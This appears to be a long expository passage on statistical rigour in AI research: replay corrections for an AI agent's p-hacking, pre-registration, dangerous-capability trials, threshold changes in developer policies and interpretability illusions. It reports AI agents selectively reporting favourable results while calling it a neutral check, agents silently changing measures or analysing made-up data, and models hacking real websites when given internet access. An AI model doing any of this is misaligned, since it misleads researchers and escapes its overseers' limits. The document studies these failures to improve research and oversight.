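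2. Run the agent's final analysis code on each subsample, and separate those that give a p-value of $u$ or less from the rest.
3. Start the agent afresh with the original prompt on some subsamples from each group.
4. Record how often it chooses the same analysis again: $a_1$ is the share in the group with low p-values and $a_0$ is the share in the other group.

The corrected p-value is

$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{u\,a_1}{u\,a_1 + (1-u)\,a_0}$$

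By Bayes' rule, this estimates how often the analysis would give a p-value of $u$ or less if there were no effect, among the cases where the agent chooses that analysis. The p-value stays at $u$ if the agent chooses the analysis equally often in both groups, and goes up if the agent chooses it mainly when the result looks good.

In one test, Luna received survey data from 46 countries and a request for the most compelling finding about immigration and support for welfare. The request was written as if by a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank. Luna tried six outcomes and reported that people in countries with more immigrants were less likely to hold the government responsible for the unemployed (p = 0.0123). While working, it described trying the other outcomes as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", then chose this one because "it has the clearest negative estimate".

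In the replays, Luna chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 subsamples with low p-values and 32 of 500 others. The formula gives a corrected p-value of 0.030, so the result remains significant. A Bonferroni correction for the six outcomes would have given 0.074. The replay correction raises the p-value less because Luna did not always choose the outcome with the smallest p-value.

In the simulated trial, the correction reduced Luna's false passes from 98% to 5%. Luna chose the same analysis in 10% of the subsamples with low p-values and in 0.3% of the others. The typical correction multiplied the p-value by 19, so the original p-value had to be below about 0.0026 for the corrected one to stay under 0.05.

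The correction also misses some real effects. The next table shows how often each approach detected the effect when Gunsilius and colleagues made the program raise employment.

| Real increase in employment | Test chosen in advance | Luna's chosen analysis, run on new data | Luna's result, corrected by replaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 points | 79% | 68% | 49% |
| 9.6 points | 99% | 98% | 88% |

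New data therefore remain the better choice when researchers can get them. Replaying is mainly useful for data that nobody can collect again, such as a survey from the 1990s. It also takes a lot of computing. Gunsilius and colleagues replayed Luna 3,000 times to correct one result from the fast-food survey. At $1.68 a run, that would cost about $5,000.

The method relies on the agent to describe its analysis accurately and to recognize when two analyses are the same. It also assumes that the agent's preferences are similar on small and large datasets, and more replays can't fix a mismatch. Finally, the agent must choose the same analysis often enough to measure. In 19 of 99 simulated datasets, the agent never chose it again in any replay, so the correction was unavailable and the finding counted as a failure.

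For narrowing, the most important assumption is that the researcher wrote the prompt without looking at the data and never revised it. If the researcher sees in the agent's results that the claim failed and asks for a narrower one, the researcher has made part of the selection, and that part can't be replayed. But the researcher could tell the agent at the start to test a claim, study any failure, narrow the claim and try again. Each replay would repeat the whole process, including the failures. In principle, this would correct for narrowing without a count of the attempts, though the agent might settle on a different narrowed claim nearly every time.

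### What the m-value measures

Miao and colleagues propose another way to judge a result when nobody knows what else the analyst tried. They have agents with opposing and neutral beliefs run thousands of analyses of the same data, keep those that pass review, and ask how extreme the reported result is by comparison. If $t_0$ is the reported result and $T$ is the result of an analysis drawn at random from this collection, the m-value is

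$$m = 2 \times \min\big\{P(T \le t_0),\; P(T \ge t_0)\big\}$$

A p-value compares a result with what the same analysis would give on new data if there were no effect, while an m-value compares it with what other reasonable analyses give on the same data. For example, one of the human teams reported a negative effect of immigration 12.2 standard errors from zero, which gives a tiny p-value. The result's m-value was 0.03, because few other reasonable analyses gave one as extreme. The collection for this question contained 4,392 analyses and cost about $100.

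Of the human teams' results, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if they were typical of the collection. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40%. Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of substantial selective reporting. Some of the excess may not come from selective reporting, because about a fifth of the human analyses used types of statistical model that the agents never used.

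The m-value does not measure whether an effect is real. If a sample shows an effect by luck, most reasonable analyses of it will find that effect, and the m-value will look ordinary. The same applies to a truth probe that scores 188 out of 200 on geography because the statements happened to suit it. Reanalyzing those 200 statements would mostly give similar scores, and only testing the probe on new statements would show that the score was luck.

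The m-value also does not measure whether the analyst selected the result. Luna's immigration finding had an unremarkable m-value of 0.23, yet in the replays Luna was 2.4 times as likely to report that analysis when it looked good as it was overall. The m-value also depends on which agents supply the comparison. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding agents with extreme anti-immigration views could make an extreme anti-immigration result look normal, with no change to the result or the data. Miao and colleagues accept this and say that anyone reporting an m-value should also report how they built the collection.

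### Pre-registering for the next model

Other remedies try to prevent the search instead of correcting for it. Ordinary pre-registration works because the data don't exist yet, but a language model is always available, so a researcher can secretly run the whole experiment before registering it. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a way around this:

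1. Develop the experiment on current models, trying as many prompts and settings as necessary.
2. Register the final prompts, settings, data and analysis, along with a rule precise enough for an outsider to tell which future models qualify.
3. Wait for a company to release the first model that qualifies.
4. Run the registered experiment on that model and report the result.

The researcher can't tune the experiment to a model that doesn't exist. To see how well this works, Thomas and colleagues tested 11 combinations of prompts and settings, or setups, on 20 models, using two tasks with known answers. In one task, models judged whether an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, they judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time. A setup counted as a hack if the model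 labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

| Task | Hacks | Hacks that failed on the next model | Share of all valid scores that counted as hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) | 12% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (72.7%) | 24% |

In the food task, a setup that had hacked one model was barely more likely than average to hack the next (27%, compared with 24% for all setups). With peer reviews, such a setup hacked the next model 26% of the time, about twice the overall rate, so some of these hacks exploited a weakness that different models shared.

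A quarter is still a high rate of false passes, because the pass mark of 53 out of 100 was low. Someone tossing a coin for each food diary would reach it about 31% of the time, and an ordinary test at the 5% level would require 59. The protocol removes the advantage of having searched, but it doesn't correct for a low pass mark.

Thomas and colleagues also registered their own experiment in March 2026, six days before the release of the next eligible model, Grok 4.20. Seven setups had hacked the model released just before the registration, and six of them failed on Grok. A cheating researcher could do somewhat better by registering the setup with the highest score on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often, but at least 60% of hacks still failed. Real effects found on one model were about as likely to reappear on the next model as in a repeat test of the same model.

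### Narrowing again at each release

For someone who registered on a random day, the median wait for the next eligible model was about ten days. This short wait makes a single test quick, but it also lets a researcher whose claim fails register a narrower one and try again soon.

The protocol prevents tuning within each test but does not limit the number of tests. The 20 models came out over 293 days, or about 24 a year. If a false claim had an independent 5% chance of passing at each release, a researcher who narrowed the claim and registered it again every time would have a 71% chance of at least one false pass within a year.

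Testing each narrower claim on a new release makes the failed attempts easier to count. An agent that could test 24 narrower claims in an afternoon would need a year, and each claim would have a dated registration. If the registrations are public, readers can see the earlier failures, and the researcher can divide the 5% significance level among the releases, for example by halving it each time.

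Testing on a new model also doesn't fully substitute for fresh data, because the test items stay the same and different models often do well on the same items. If the probe did well on geography because those 200 statements happened to be easy, they would probably be easy for a probe of the next model too, and a claim narrowed to geography could pass again for the same reason. The researcher should register a new set of statements as well as a new model. The protocol can't help someone who wants to know about a particular model already in use.

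Researchers could also register many versions privately and reveal only the one that works. Of the six models released after Thomas and colleagues registered their experiment, four were hacked by at least one setup, so someone who had secretly registered all 11 setups would often have had a success to report. The registration site AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicates, and OSF, another registration site, makes registrations public after a delay. Neither measure would necessarily stop someone who spread the versions over several sites or colleagues.

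### Locking the evaluation file

A registration is usually a document, so a researcher can still change the grading instructions or scoring code unnoticed. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, tested whether language models could work out the laws of imaginary worlds, such as one where force is proportional to speed. The grading criteria were in ordinary language, which is easy to reword after an inconvenient result.

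Before running each experiment, Zhang put the predictions, prompts, pass criteria and grading scripts into one file and calculated its SHA-256 hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. Zhang recorded the hash in the file's header and marked that version with a permanent label in Git, a version-control system. Each time someone saves a change to the project, an automatic check recalculates the hash and rejects the change if the result doesn't match the recorded one. If a criterion turns out to be flawed, Zhang keeps the old file, creates a new version with its own hash, and must disclose this when publishing any results under the new version.

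This suits narrowing because each narrowed claim can become a new version while the failed ones remain visible. But the lock protects the file only after its creation, so it can't show that nobody ran the experiment beforehand. A person who controls the project can also switch off the checks or rewrite the project's history. Depositing the hash with an independent registry would at least establish the date.

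### Objections to pre-registering AI experiments

Vaccaro, whose template asks researchers to disclose their pilot tests, responds to several objections. One comes from the economist John Horton and two co-authors, who doubt that pre-registration helps much when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. They think it makes sense for expensive experiments, where the cost already discourages people from trying many versions. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need it more, because nothing else discourages people from doing so. Researchers who pool published studies can also reanalyze their data at almost no cost, and registering those projects is now widely accepted.

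Low costs also help skeptics, who can test exactly the narrowed claim on new items for a few dollars. That would be a better check than any registration, but Vaccaro doubts that busy reviewers will do it. Publishing the code lets others repeat the final experiment but doesn't reveal the versions that failed.

Another objection is that researchers can explore freely and then register whatever worked. The template's questions about pilot tests are meant to address this, though Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can lie. Honest researchers can also register in advance how they would narrow a claim. The template allows staged plans, such as switching to harder questions if pilot accuracy is above 90%. A researcher could similarly register a fallback claim, with its own share of the 5%, in case the first one fails, so that the number of possible claims is known before the first test.

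Plans also change after registration. Vaccaro accepts this if researchers disclose and justify the change, and the experiment by Thomas and colleagues shows why disclosure helps. The seven setups in their registered test came from GPT 5.4, which their registration had not listed among the earlier models. They disclose this in a footnote, so readers can check whether it mattered. The change did not help them, because the five setups that had hacked the previous model, GPT 5.3 Chat, all failed on Grok.

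Unreported changes are harder to deal with, and when an agent runs the experiment, the researcher may not know about them either. The two systems that Luo and colleagues audited sometimes used a different measure from the one the user had asked for. They also sometimes ran tests on part of the data, or on data they had made up, without mentioning it in the paper. A locked evaluation file would still pass its automatic check if the agent did not follow it, so someone would have to compare the file with the agent's logs to find out.

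## Dangerous-capability tests, where missing a danger is the worse error

A dangerous-capability evaluation checks whether an AI model can do something seriously harmful, or help people do it. The usual null hypothesis is that the model makes no difference, so a statistically significant result is a sign of danger. A false positive might delay a release or burden users with needless safeguards, but a false negative could lead a developer to release a model that helps someone kill a great many people.

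Corrections for multiple testing reduce false alarms but make a test more likely to miss a real danger. Suppose a test would detect a real danger 80% of the time at the 5% significance level. A Bonferroni correction for ten tests lowers the level to 0.5%, and the test then detects the danger only 47% of the time.

### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early study that ran into this problem. OpenAI wanted a tripwire that would show whether GPT-4 gave people more access to dangerous biological information than the internet alone. Such an improvement over existing resources is called uplift.

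The study had 100 participants, 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. The experts given GPT-4 used a special version that answered dangerous questions directly. Everyone did five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Graders who didn't know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult people found it.

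Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts without it, and 0.82 points higher on completeness. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41. OpenAI found no clear difference on the other three metrics.

Five metrics, five tasks and two groups gave 50 comparisons. None was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift". But it added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only comparison tested.

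Correcting for all 50 comparisons would lower the significance level from 5% to 0.1%. With 25 people in each half of a group, a real difference of 0.7 standard deviations would then be significant 23% of the time instead of 79%.

### The dispute over the correction

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI had used the wrong test. He thought the Bonferroni correction was meant for researchers who make a large number of comparisons without a clear hypothesis, but this study had one obvious question, whether the model made people more accurate. He called the analysis the opposite of p-hacking because, in his view, an unnecessary correction had hidden an effect instead of creating one.

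Marcus has a good point about the main question, but OpenAI listed five metrics without saying which one would decide the result. Picking total accuracy after learning that it was significant amounts to choosing the best of several measures, which the correction is meant to guard against.

Some of his other evidence is weaker. He points out that more experts reached 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it on all five tasks, and that five coin tosses would all come up tails only 1 time in 32. But the same 50 experts did every task, so if the GPT-4 group happened to be slightly more skilled, it would tend to lead on all of them. The gap that alarmed him most was on a task where 4 of 25 experts reached 8 with GPT-4 and 1 of 25 did without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, at least four of those five successes would still fall in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

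These figures don't show that the model was safe either, because they are compatible with an increase of up to about 28 percentage points in the share of experts reaching that score. Marcus recommended a larger study of experts, with a single pre-registered test and no correction, which would have settled the argument about which test to use.

OpenAI itself warned against relying on statistical significance, writing that in evaluations of risk, "false negatives are potentially much more costly than false positives". It also acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects. It had limited the number of participants partly because each would learn something about creating biological threats.

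How cautious to be depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. If it is 20 times as bad, precautions are worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. A p-value does not give this probability, and a fixed significance level does not reflect how bad each error is.

### The Active Site trial

Two years later, a larger study tested what people could do in a laboratory instead of on paper. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by the research group Active Site with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, 76 of them could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

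The participants worked on five tasks with harmless materials. The pre-registered primary outcome was completing three core tasks that together resembled making a virus.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, those who completed the study | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

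Nine people completed the core tasks, far fewer than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Access might therefore have lowered people's chances of success by about a quarter, or it might have more than doubled them.

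The researchers also replaced the registered statistical test with one better suited to small numbers, and lowered the planned pass mark for one core task to match what their own staff could achieve. They made both changes before learning which participants had used AI, so they could not have chosen the changes to favor either conclusion.

### How two readers can narrow the same result

Someone who expects AI to be dangerous and someone who expects it to be safe can both find support in this trial.

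| Kind of narrowing | Alarmed reader | Reassured reader |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting the scope | AI helped with cell culture among people who completed the study | AI did not help novices complete the core tasks |
| Changing the measure | People with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner (P = 0.02) | No single task shows a significant difference after correcting for four tasks |
| Lowering the bar | AI helped people get further, even if they didn't finish | AI had some effect, but probably not more than a 2.6-fold one |

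A reader alarmed by one result has picked it from many possible results. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four individual tasks, because they regarded each as a separate skill. A Bonferroni correction would have lowered the significance threshold to 0.0125, and even the cell culture result, with a p-value of 0.025, would have missed it. The cell culture analysis also excluded people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, and their reasons could have differed between the groups.

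When the researchers broke the tasks into steps, the group with AI was ahead at 21 of 22. That makes the trend look stronger, but the steps are not independent, because a person who reaches a late step of a task has usually completed the earlier ones.

The reassured reader has a stronger case with the primary outcome, because the researchers chose it in advance. But with so few successes, a p-value of 0.759 is weak evidence of safety. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

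Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports no significant advantage on the core tasks but describes a positive trend. A co-author writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead emphasizes that the trial's result surprised most experts and led several to lower their estimates of the current risk. Both descriptions are accurate, but a policymaker could not tell from either whether the possible effect is small enough to accept.

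### Requiring evidence of safety

Marcus pointed out that researchers can't prove a null hypothesis. A study can't show that a model has no effect, but it can rule out effects above a certain size. A developer who says a model is safe enough could therefore be required to show that any danger is smaller than some margin, as in a non-inferiority trial.

Let $D$ be the true size of the danger, such as the increase in people's success rate, and let $M$ be the largest acceptable value, set before the test. The null hypothesis is now that the model is too dangerous:

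$$D \ge M$$

If $U$ is the 95% upper confidence bound on $D$, the safety claim passes only if

$$U < M$$

With this rule, false reassurance happens at most 5% of the time. A study also can't pass merely because it is too small to find anything, since a small sample gives a wide confidence interval and therefore a high upper bound.

Reversing the test also makes the usual corrections for multiple testing protect against the more serious error. If a developer tests ten versions of a safety claim until one passes, a stricter significance level reduces the chance of approving a dangerous model. If the model must instead be shown to be safe in each of ten areas, no correction is needed, for the same reason that none was needed when the truth probe had to be accurate on every topic.

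In the Active Site trial, the upper end of the confidence interval for the primary outcome was 2.62, so a claim that AI less than triples novices' success rate would have passed, but a claim that it less than doubles the rate would have failed. If AI makes no difference and 6% of people in each group succeed, a trial would need about 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling. The actual trial had about 77 people per group, and the METR post puts its cost at $1.9 million.

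Setting the margin requires a judgment about how much harm is acceptable, which can't be made by statistics. Forecasts like those in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* can help inform that judgment. Forecasters predicted that if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. A fivefold margin would therefore be too large for anyone who would not accept a doubling of that risk.

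### What 60 failures can show

In many tests of danger, no attempt succeeds. Suppose testers make 60 independent attempts to get a model to complete a harmful task, and all of them fail. If the real success rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{60}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-U)^{60} = 0.05, \qquad U = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%$$

A good shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of attempts.

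| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 60 failures would barely meet a 5% margin and would not meet a 1% margin. Whether 5% is low enough depends on how often people can try. At a success rate of 4.9%, someone who tries 20 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The bound also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the testers ran ten prompts six times each, and each prompt gave the same result every time, they would have only ten independent attempts, and the upper bound would be 26%.

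Even a large number of failures is evidence only about the conditions of the test. The 4.9% bound applies to the model, tools and kinds of prompts the testers used. Someone with a better method could succeed much more often.

### Proving "can" and proving "cannot"

If a model completes a dangerous task and the testers verify the result, they have proved that it can do the task, even if they tried a thousand prompts first. They are claiming only that some way of succeeding exists, so they don't need to correct for how many prompts they tried.

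The success has to be real, however. A model that picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question after many tries may have guessed, but if it writes a program that breaks into a locked test computer, the testers can run the program again to check that it works. They also shouldn't use the best of a thousand prompts to estimate how often the model succeeds, unless they run that prompt again and count all the results.

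A single success can matter even when successes are extremely rare. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi describes an evaluation in which Anthropic's models were unintentionally given open internet access 141,006 times. Models hacked real websites in three incidents, or about one per 47,000 occasions. A test with 60 attempts would have had about a 0.1% chance of catching one. Zvi adds that Anthropic did not notice until it reviewed its records after similar events at OpenAI.

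Proving that a model cannot do something is much harder than proving that it can, because the claim covers every way of using the model. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools and training to bring out a model's best performance, and any form of it that hasn't been tried might reveal the capability. OpenAI, for example, gave GPT-4 no web browsing or data-analysis tools and limited sessions to five hours. Students used the standard version of the model and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards.

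Skill at using a model may matter too. Walsh (2024) describes a RAND Corporation study in which teams planned biological attacks. Some teams struggled with the chatbots' safety features, so the researchers added a team that was very experienced with language models. It scored almost twice as high as the corresponding teams. RAND concluded that the makeup of a team seemed to matter more than its access to a model, but the result also shows how much a test can depend on whom the researchers recruit.

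In the Active Site trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image for a model to examine, though doing so might have helped them find mistakes. But Hong and colleagues found that heavier users did no better at cell culture. This is some evidence against the idea that people failed because they used the models too little, although struggling participants may have asked for more help.

### When "cannot" becomes narrower

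Researchers usually handle these gaps by narrowing the claim to the conditions they tested. The narrower claim is honest, but it leaves out untested conditions that may matter more.

| Narrowed claim | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 gives people little help when it has no tools | The same model with web browsing and data analysis |
| AI models give novices little help in the laboratory | Help for experts |
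| Models from mid-2025 give novices little help | Later models |

Narrowing is more of a problem here than for the truth probe. Users of a probe that works only on geography can stick to geography, but if a model is claimed to be safe only without tools, an attacker can add tools. The narrower claim is useful only if something keeps people within its limits, such as controls on who can use the model and how.

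The restriction to novices matters for the same reason. An expert may need less help to do serious harm, and may be better at spotting a model's mistakes. The METR post says the trial directly addressed only one threat, novices doing laboratory work they otherwise couldn't, and that studies of expert teams will be much harder to run. Later written tests have found clearer gains, including among biologists with PhDs, but they do not show what the participants could do in a laboratory.

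The measure has also changed. Until recently, developers could help rule out danger by showing that their models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks. Models now beat experts on most of these, so the METR post calls for more laboratory trials. Trials are closer to the harm that people worry about, which is a good reason to prefer them. But the first large trial also had more reassuring results than the benchmarks, so anyone who wants reassuring results has a reason to switch.

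Trials are also slow. Four new frontier models came out while this one was running. The METR post suggests running trials about twice a year and using benchmarks in between, but only where developers can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which they can't do once they have let people download it.

### Patching a model and testing it again

When a model fails a safety test, its developer can change the model instead of the claim. Suppose testers send the model 60 harmful requests and it helps with six. The developer trains it to decline those six, sends the same 60 again and gets no harmful answers.

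Testing a patched model differs from narrowing a failed claim because the model has changed. The old model's failure does not count against the new one in the way that a probe's failure on chemistry counts against a claim about all topics. Finding and fixing faults is a main purpose of testing.

But the second test is much weaker than it looks. If the patch affected only those six requests, the model would still help with about 10% of new ones. The clean score seems to show a rate below 5%, but the developer has only removed the examples that revealed the problem. Testing on 60 new requests would almost certainly expose a 10% rate, since a model that helps that often has only about a 0.2% chance of giving no harmful answers.

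The old requests can still show whether a fault has returned, but to measure safety, the testers need requests that were not used in developing the patch.

Using new requests each time still gives the developer repeated chances to pass by luck. Suppose the margin is 5%, the model's true rate of harmful answers is exactly 5%, and none of the patches changes that rate. The model then has a 4.6% chance of giving no harmful answers to 60 new requests. Over ten rounds, the chance that this happens at least once is 38%.

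The halving budget described earlier solves this with little extra testing. It keeps the total risk of a false pass below 5% by requiring more clean answers after each patch.

| Test | Significance level | New requests needed, with no harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.5% | 72 |
| After one patch | 1.25% | 86 |
| After two patches | 0.63% | 99 |
| After three patches | 0.31% | 113 |

Each further patch adds only about 14 requests to the next test. That is little extra work for a developer who can easily generate new requests, but it would be a lot in a laboratory trial.

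A patch can also change the claim from "the model cannot do this" to "the model will not do this". A model that has learned to decline a request may still have the dangerous knowledge, and someone who gets around the safeguards can use it. The developer then needs evidence about how well the safeguards hold up. A test of ordinary requests does not provide that evidence.

### Changing the threshold

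A developer can also leave the model unchanged and change what counts as dangerous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has revised its thresholds several times, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists these changes and the reasons for them.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The ability to replicate and adapt without human help now leads to more testing, not automatically to stronger safeguards | At the level first set, this ability would not require the stronger safeguards |
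| October 2024 | A case that the model is far enough from a threshold replaces tests specified in advance | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best tests change often |
| May 2026 | A revised threshold for help with new chemical and biological weapons | To track the threat of concern better |
| July 2026 | Steady or slowing AI progress does not count as dramatic acceleration, even if it would have been far slower without AI | The trend might simply continue instead of speeding up |

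The second change partly reverses the burden of proof, since Anthropic now has to argue that a model is safe enough. But it lets the company choose the tests after it has seen how the model performs. At the same time, Anthropic dropped a sixfold safety buffer from its testing method, saying that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to set a precise one. That may be true, but a margin chosen after the results are known is easy to fit to them, as Europe's drug regulator warned in its guidance on non-inferiority.

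Zvi thinks the revised weapons threshold is too narrow. It depends on whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts, which Zvi considers a reasonable main concern but not the only way a model could help create a new weapon.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

The July 2026 change concerned the risk that AI will speed up AI research so much that people lose control of it. One way to cross the policy's threshold is for Anthropic to observe or expect AI progress at twice its earlier pace, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

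Anthropic had already changed how it judged this risk because its original tests could no longer rule out danger. In February 2026, it concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the models had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

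In its summary, METR (2026) criticized the survey for its small sample and its wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. With only the report's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

By August, the evidence was closer to the threshold. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic still considered the threshold unmet but was less confident than before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2" in the public version of its report, but wrote in the private version that it was plausible the factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

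An estimate of 1.97 supports the claim "below 2" only if it is accurate to within 0.03. If Anthropic had required an upper bound below 2, the claim would almost certainly have failed. In a November 2026 review of the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic announced on November 10 that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. According to a document published the day before, the company's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the first judgment is about where the company's research is heading and the second is about a single model.

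The change from "not met" in August to "met" in November could therefore reflect a real change in Anthropic's models and expectations. Revising a claim for this reason differs from revising it to avoid a failed test. But some people thought the threshold had been crossed earlier. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra (2026) reached that view in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, four days before the announcement.

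It is hard to tell whether Anthropic revised the threshold in July to avoid crossing it. Anthropic attributes the revision to discussion of how to define the threshold, not to test results, and only four months later it declared the revised threshold met. That counts against such a motive. However, the revision took effect a week before the cut-off date for the August report, when Anthropic presumably had a good idea of how fast its research was going.

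Outsiders have few ways to check. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers move faster.

Zvi expects any leading developer to change a threshold, or find another way around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects developers to take precautions if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, since otherwise nobody would dare to make strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar for changing them, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold. A developer could partly meet this demand by applying each new threshold only to models it has not yet tested, and by reporting for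 a time whether its models would have crossed the old one.

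## Interpretability findings that hold only under some choices

To explain how a neural network produces its outputs, interpretability researchers sometimes pick a neuron, a single unit of the network, and look for a theme in the sentences that activate it most strongly. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) showed that this method can be misleading in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. A neuron could appear to encode one simple concept while encoding something far more complex, partly because common text datasets cover only narrow slices of possible English. A survey, *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), reports that the neurons in the BERT study showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four datasets.

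Suppose a neuron responds to dates in encyclopedia articles and to insults in film reviews. The claim "this neuron detects dates" fails, but "this neuron detects dates in encyclopedia articles" would pass any number of tests on new articles, because it correctly predicts which ones activate the neuron. The narrower claim is still a poor explanation of what the neuron does, because it leaves out the response to insults. Testing on new encyclopedia articles guards against a chance result but would not reveal this omission.

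### How researchers test circuits

Many researchers have recently looked for circuits, subsets of a network's parts and connections that supposedly produce a given behavior. They often test with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should finish with "Mary". GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, has 32,491 connections between its parts, and a researcher might claim that 200 of them do this task.

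To find a circuit, researchers usually run the model on the original prompt and on a corrupted version, such as one with different names. For each connection, they measure or estimate how much the answer changes when its signal comes from the corrupted run, and they keep the connections with the largest effects. To test the circuit, they ablate everything outside it, replacing those signals with zeros, averages or signals from the corrupted prompt. The circuit is faithful if the model still behaves much as before.

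Suppose a researcher claims that the 200 connections reproduce the full model's answer on 90% of prompts, but they do so on only 82%. The researcher can narrow the claim in the same three ways as with the truth probe.

| Kind of narrowing | Narrowed claim | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting the scope | 90% on prompts that name Mary first | Whether other prompts use a different circuit |
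| Lowering the bar | 80% on all prompts | What the rest of the network contributes |
| Changing the measure | 90% on all prompts when the other connections carry averages instead of zeros | Whether the averages help the circuit |

Changing the measure is especially easy in interpretability. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant details of the ablation. It concludes that the task a circuit must perform depends on the ablation, so two ablations test different claims. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared a strict test, which keeps only the chosen connections, with a common looser test, which keeps every outgoing connection of any part with a chosen connection. The looser test raised the apparent accuracy of circuits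 by up to 85 percentage points.

Formal tests also involve choices that can make them lenient. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) includes a test for unnecessary connections, whose null hypothesis is that removing a given connection makes a real difference. A circuit passes if the test finds no unnecessary connections. A small sample or a correction for multiple testing makes such connections harder to detect, so the circuit passes more easily, as in tests for danger.

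### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time didn't correct for the number of spots tested, so it found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to track the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods have similar problems, since many produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

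The remedy it proposes is to run the same analysis on random networks and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{1 + \text{number of random networks tested}}$$

In one experiment, probes used BERT's activations to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The probes beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they weren't significantly better at any layer than probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the task was to identify parts of speech instead, only the probes on BERT's middle layers beat those on the random copies.

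Probes do well on random networks because the activations still carry information about the words in the sentence. A word like "awful" indicates the sentiment, and enough of that information survives the random layers for a probe to find it. The probe's accuracy therefore isn't evidence that the model has learned anything about sentiment. A probe can be over 90% accurate while the more interesting claim, that the model represents truth, remains unsupported.

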